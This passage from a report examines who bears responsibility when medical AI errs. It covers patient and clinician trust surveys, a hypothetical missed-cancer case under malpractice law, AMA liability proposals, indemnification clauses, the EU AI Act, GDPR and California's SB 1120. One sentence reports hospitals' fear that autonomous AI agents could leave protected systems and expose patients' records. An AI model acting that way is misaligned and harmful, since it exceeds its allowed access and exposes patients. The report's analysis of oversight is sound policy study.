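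Patients also differed over how much they wanted to know about the use of AI. One compared it to a plumber's tools, which a customer doesn't ask about. Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Some physicians feared that mentioning it would confuse patients. This reluctance to discuss AI makes it easier for value choices to stay hidden, because patients who don't know about the software, or would rather not hear about it, will not ask who set its cut-offs.

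Concern about responsibility also appears outside cancer care. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 129 patients and 64 staff in Norwegian clinics that test nerve and brain function. 54% of patients and 70% of staff were concerned about unclear responsibility for mistakes, and both groups strongly agreed that staff should keep the final decision.

The Norwegian patients worried more about how people would use the AI than about its ability. Sixty-five percent were concerned about staff relying on it too much, and the same share about being unable to speak to a doctor when they needed one. Only 26% were concerned that AI is still worse than a doctor. Of the patients invited, 11% took part, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

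### Trust among acute-care clinicians

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and 79% thought relying on AI too much could harm patients. Fewer, 47%, agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The average answer to that question was 3.35 out of 5, so many of those who didn't agree were probably neutral.

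Their trust depended heavily on how sick the patient was. Three-quarters would trust AI's recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 47% would for a patient who was getting worse and 44% for one in intensive care. This fits Chow's rule, since mistakes do more harm when patients are sicker. A hospital that used the same confidence threshold for every patient would ignore this difference.

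The survey recorded beliefs about how understanding affects trust, but it did not test whether understanding helps clinicians trust the right answers. An emergency physician told the interviewers that an AI's output has to "make logical sense". That is a sensible minimum requirement, but a wrong answer can also make sense, as it did to some experts in the blood-cell study.

Every clinician surveyed rated transparency as important or very important. Yet when Darla and colleagues showed the 11 interviewees mock alerts, 8 preferred one that did not mention AI, and one of them said people were tired of the term. Clinicians may care more about the reasons for a recommendation than about a label naming its source. But a doctor who doesn't know that a recommendation came from an AI can't tell the patient. The alerts also differed in other ways, so the preference may not have been due to leaving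 out AI. Several of the researchers were involved in the trial the alerts came from, which could have influenced how they presented AI.

### Wanting a doctor and having a working check

Few of the people in these studies had much experience of medical AI. Only 4 of the 51 prostate patients said that AI had played a part in their diagnosis, and 12 didn't know. Among the acute-care clinicians, 35 of 57 had never used it in practice. Probably even fewer people had encountered a system that defers, and none of the experiments on patients' trust described an AI that abstains. People who imagine a doctor checking the AI may picture someone who looks at every case and has plenty of time, rather than someone as rushed as Pell's radiologist.

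Patients' wish to have a doctor present also doesn't show that the doctor's check works. In the choice experiment, a dermatologist would have counted as present whether they examined the rash for ten minutes or glanced at the screen. Doctors also signed Cigna's denials. Patients might value a doctor's involvement just as much in such cases if nobody told them how little the doctor had checked.

Researchers could test this by adding the clinician's rate of catching AI mistakes to the choice experiment. Some visits would have a clinician who catches 8 of every 10 mistakes, some a clinician who catches 2, and some a clinician whose rate isn't given. If people valued all three equally, the clinician's presence would be reassuring them regardless of how many mistakes the clinician caught. If they placed much less value on the clinician who catches 2, hospitals that advertise human review would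 have a reason to measure how many mistakes it catches.

Stated intentions may also differ from what patients do. Nobody in the advertisement experiment booked an appointment, and a patient with only one clinic nearby may go there despite distrusting its AI. Better evidence would come from a screening service that already defers cases. It could tell a random half of the women it invites how the software and the radiologists divide the work, then compare how many in each half attend, how many ask for a second opinion, and how many return for the next screening.

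## Laws, professional rules and contracts that assign responsibility

The Belgian patients wanted a physician behind every diagnosis, and American law usually holds health care providers liable when a patient is harmed. This is true in most states, with or without AI, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports his remarks from a conference. Laws and contracts are good evidence of who must formally answer for harm or pay for it. They don't show whether that party deserved the blame, or whether anyone enforced the rule.

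### Joan Pell's case under malpractice law

Suppose Pell sues the radiologist in an American court. To win, she must prove that the radiologist owed her a duty, that they broke it, and that this harmed her. The duty is easy to prove, because a radiologist who reads a patient's image owes her reasonable care even if they never meet. To establish whether the radiologist broke that duty, expert witnesses would argue about what a careful radiologist would have done with the same image and information. A wrong reading isn't automatically negligent, and Pell would lose if the jury believed that most competent radiologists would have cleared the image.

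Proving that the mistake caused the harm can be harder. Suppose Pell dies after the fourteen-month delay cut her chance of survival from 90% to 75%. Of every 100 women in her position, 25 die, and 10 of them would have died without the delay. The delay therefore probably caused her death (15 chances in 25, or 60%). If the delay had instead cut her chance from 60% to 45%, it probably would not have caused her death (15 in 55, or 27%). Under the traditional rule, her family could win in the first situation but not in the second, although the delay lowered her chance of survival by 15 percentage points in both. Some states avoid this result by compensating patients for the lost chance of survival.

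If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is liable for the radiologist's negligence. Many American radiologists belong to independent practices. In that case, the hospital is generally liable only if Pell reasonably believed the radiologist worked for it. In many states she could also sue the hospital for its own carelessness, for example in assigning one radiologist so many images to read in an afternoon.

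Pell could sue the developer for selling a defective product or for failing to warn about its limits. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and federal law blocks some claims over medical devices. Deferral gives the developer another defence, because the software referred her image to the radiologist instead of classifying it as normal.

A developer's contract may also protect it from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients don't normally see or agree to such licences.

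| | What Pell would have to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A careful radiologist would have called her back | Most competent radiologists would have cleared her |
| Hospital | It employed the radiologist, or its staffing or set-up was careless | The radiologist was independent and the workload was normal |
| Developer | The software was defective or lacked proper warnings | It deferred, and the licence leaves decisions to doctors |

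The court might never examine how the hospital chose its cut-offs. Pell's image scored 41, so the lower cut-off of 20 didn't hurt her. An upper cut-off of 40 instead of 70 would have put "suspicious" on the radiologist's screen, but any cut-off looks wrong in hindsight for some patient. Pell would need an expert to testify that no careful hospital would have chosen 70. A woman whose image scored 19, and was cleared by the software without anyone looking at it, would have a more direct complaint about the cut-offs but no radiologist to sue.

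Many good claims also never reach a court. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, from the nurses' malpractice insurer NSO, lists the severity of the harm and the patient's characteristics among the factors that affect a claim, because they make it more or less attractive to lawyers. American lawyers often take a share of the award instead of a fee, so a retired patient who lost no wages may struggle to find a lawyer.

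### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that gives separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy AI tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Much of the tools' development and deployment is outside physicians' control, and the AMA objects to making physicians the last barrier between AI and harm to patients. This objection is close to Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones.

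Tanner reports the AMA's principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. In Pell's case, the radiologist would probably be responsible for reading the image. The developer would be responsible for how the software scores faint densities, and for warning customers if it scores them too low. The hospital would be responsible for the cut-offs, the workload and what it told the radiologist about referred women. Thompson's approach to the problem of many hands gives almost the same division.

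Bettelheim reports that the AMA also demanded legislation in November. Under it, AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible if it caused harmful errors. If a tool injured a patient, physicians who had used it as intended would be legally protected. The patient would bring a claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of suing for malpractice. The AMA had already called for limits on physicians' liability for AI in its 2023 principles.

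The AMA supports this with cases in which the physician has a good excuse. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician might be unable to check what it had used. Legal and medical experts add that triage software could misjudge how ill a patient is without the physician knowing. In both cases the physician fails the knowledge condition for responsibility, so the argument for protection is fairly strong. It is much weaker for Pell's radiologist, who had the image and received no advice from the software.

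The AMA represents physicians, and its proposal could leave patients worse off. A doctor is often the easiest party to sue, because doctors usually carry insurance and courts have long experience of judging their work. If a law protected doctors before it became easier to sue developers, some patients would have no one to claim compensation from. Requiring developers to carry insurance would ensure that they could pay, but patients would still have to prove that the software was defective.

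The effect would also depend on what "as intended" means. If following the AI counts as using it as intended and overriding it doesn't, the protection would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI, in addition to the mock jury results.

### Indemnification clauses

In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses if someone sues. Suppose a jury awards Pell $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the hospital and 40% to the developer. If one of them has indemnified the other, it pays the full $1 million. Pell receives the same amount whichever one pays, but only the party that pays has a financial reason to fix the problem. The contract that overrides the jury's public division of fault is usually confidential.

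*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework opposes vendors' indemnification clauses. This position fits the AMA's general principle, because a developer that passes on the cost of its model's mistakes no longer pays for the risks it understands best. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, also objects to terms that put all of this risk on the clinician and calls for "real indemnification" from vendors.

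NSO describes a buyer's market and advises customers to ask developers to indemnify them, carry adequate insurance, help monitor the software, and remove disclaimers. A large hospital chain may get some of these terms, but a psychiatrist with a small practice probably has to accept the standard contract. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may resist broad indemnity, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for others.

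Vendors can reasonably argue that they shouldn't have to pay for the extra missed cancers if a hospital raises its lower cut-off from 20 to 30 to save reading time. A contract could make the vendor liable for mistakes at the cut-offs it tested, and the hospital liable for the effects of any change. It would also provide a record of who set the cut-offs.

### What hospitals and developers want

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the software performs, because it is too opaque for hospitals to find flaws easily. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control and be accountable for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Hospitals fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

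AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals and device makers could therefore both do less monitoring than either thinks is needed.

Some developers accept more liability than this. Anderson thinks the malpractice insurance that Doctronic bought for its Utah pilot may be a sign of shared liability to come. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. Hilbert was describing AI companies in general, which may be why he seems to contradict Anderson. Medicine may change more slowly because courts can already hold a licensed and insured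 professional liable.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight before anyone comes to harm. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
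- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were mostly due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

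Article 14 requires much more than a signature, and it covers most of what the Dutch benefits officials lacked. But it requires only that overseers be able to do their job, and nobody has to show how often they succeed. Most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that the AI had failed. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, if people who know about it can still follow wrong advice. The Act also sets no minimum time for each case, although a regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the work.

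The Act places these duties on companies and institutions, which risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It places no comparable duty on the individual overseer. In an American malpractice suit, by contrast, the radiologist is the obvious first defendant.

Compensation comes from other laws. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. A patient harmed by software sold after that date will have to prove that the software was defective, but not that the developer was careless, and courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. Pell could still have difficulty, because software that defers a doubtful image may not be defective.

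### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

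In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far organisations could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

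The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything. That gap looks a lot like agency laundering, whether or not anyone intended it.

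It is unclear how far the ruling applies to medicine. If software clears women and nobody reads their images, Article 22 probably applies even without the ruling. Selective prediction, where a radiologist reads an image with "no sign of cancer" beside it, is a harder case. In the German screening study, radiologists using the software sent only about 5% of the examinations it tagged as normal to a consensus conference. As with the Polish clerks, the low figure could mean either that they drew strongly on the software or that it was rarely wrong. A court would learn more from a test with deliberately wrong tags.

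For Pell herself, the ruling offers little. The software withheld its answer, so the radiologist had no score to draw on.

### California's law on insurers' denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. An AI tool may not base its output only on data about groups of patients. The law does not stop software from approving care by itself.

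California openly chose this asymmetry as a value judgment. A wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. In terms of Chow's rule, the legislature decided that a wrong denial is harmful enough to require a person to review every denial.

A doctor who signs a denial without opening the patient's file, as Cigna's reportedly did, would violate SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to obtain the insurer's records and notice how fast its doctors were signing. The law doesn't cover the Medicare Advantage plans in the nH Predict lawsuits, because federal rules govern those. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that health plans should disclose how their AI tools work and whether a qualified physician reviewed a decision. With that information, patients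 could at least ask questions, though the physician's review might still have lasted only a second or two.

### Ben Green's criticism, and a reply

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that a person can override the algorithm, and others demand that the person's involvement be meaningful. Green's argument runs as follows:

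1. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and correct its unfairness.
2. The research shows that people often can't. They follow wrong advice, and they also override right advice.
3. So the policies don't protect people as promised.
4. But they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and they let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the person overseeing it.

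The second step fits much of the evidence from experiments, but it isn't true everywhere. Allegheny County's workers, for example, corrected many of their tool's mistakes. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that its planned oversight works, then to submit the justification and the evidence to public review before it goes ahead.

American and European law also supports the fourth step, by giving human involvement legal effects that go beyond appearances. The Alabama developer escaped liability because doctors made the final decisions. Under Article 22, genuine human involvement removes the right to contest an automated decision. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice. (Software that analyses images, like that at Pell's hospital,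 does not qualify.) In each case, a person's presence removes another protection. That is reasonable if the person is an effective check, but the law seldom requires proof that they are.

Defenders of these policies can reply that a named reviewer at least gives people someone to question and sue. This is a substantial benefit. Pell could make the radiologist explain the reading under oath, while Polish jobseekers had no one who could defend the points behind their profiles. A lawsuit against the radiologist can also lead to others, because her lawyers can demand documents from the hospital and the developer.

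The reply works best when the reviewer's own mistake caused the harm. When something else caused it, suing the reviewer may end the search for the cause too early. An insurer might settle with Pell for the radiologist's share on condition that she keep the terms confidential, and nobody would then look at the workload. The reply also doesn't justify a requirement that releases developers from liability, since a patient who can now sue a doctor but can no longer sue the developer is not clearly better off.

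### Whether anyone must disclose the threshold

None of these rules clearly entitles Pell to know who chose 20 and 70, and why. Several come part of the way.

| Source of the duty | What it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer's main design choices and the reasons for them | Regulators and official assessors |
| GDPR | The logic of an automated decision | The person affected |
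| SB 1120 | The insurer's policies on using and overseeing AI, and the tool itself | State regulators, for the tool |
| US rule on health records | Certain information about AI in electronic records | Doctors and other users |
| US malpractice suit | Relevant documents that a court makes the parties produce | The parties |

The AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers to keep a technical file that gives the reasons for key design choices and states what the system is designed to optimise. This should cover a cut-off that the developer set. But patients have no right to see the file, and a hospital that picks its own cut-offs within the range the developer allows has no matching duty to record its reasons.

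The GDPR entitles people affected by automated decisions to information about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman, who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check, was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data. It also held that a court or regulator must weigh any trade secrets against her rights. Such an explanation might show the cut-off but not who set it. The right to an explanation may not apply if a hospital's radiologist genuinely makes the decision.

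American doctors may not know the reasons for a cut-off either. According to the AMA, one federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by algorithms, and another requires developers of electronic health records to give users certain information about the AI in them. The second rule, as originally adopted, covers things such as a tool's purpose, training data and performance, but not the value judgement behind a cut-off. At the end of 2025, the government proposed dropping most of these disclosures. A physician could therefore have a duty to watch for a cut-off that treats some patients unfairly, without any right to know how it was chosen.

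A lawsuit can give Pell more information than any of these rules, but only if the hospital kept a record and the court lets Pell see it. Most American states protect some of a hospital's internal quality reviews from disclosure, to encourage frank discussion.

Hospitals also have a legal incentive not to write down their reasons. A committee that recorded "we expect this cut-off to miss 12 cancers a year" would be acting responsibly, but Pell's lawyer would read that sentence to the jury. In mock-jury experiments published by the economist Kip Viscusi in 2000, jurors tended to punish companies more severely if the companies had weighed the cost of safety against lives. A law requiring hospitals to record their thresholds might therefore need to bar lawyers from using the mere existence of the record as evidence of negligence, while still letting them argue that the threshold was unreasonable.
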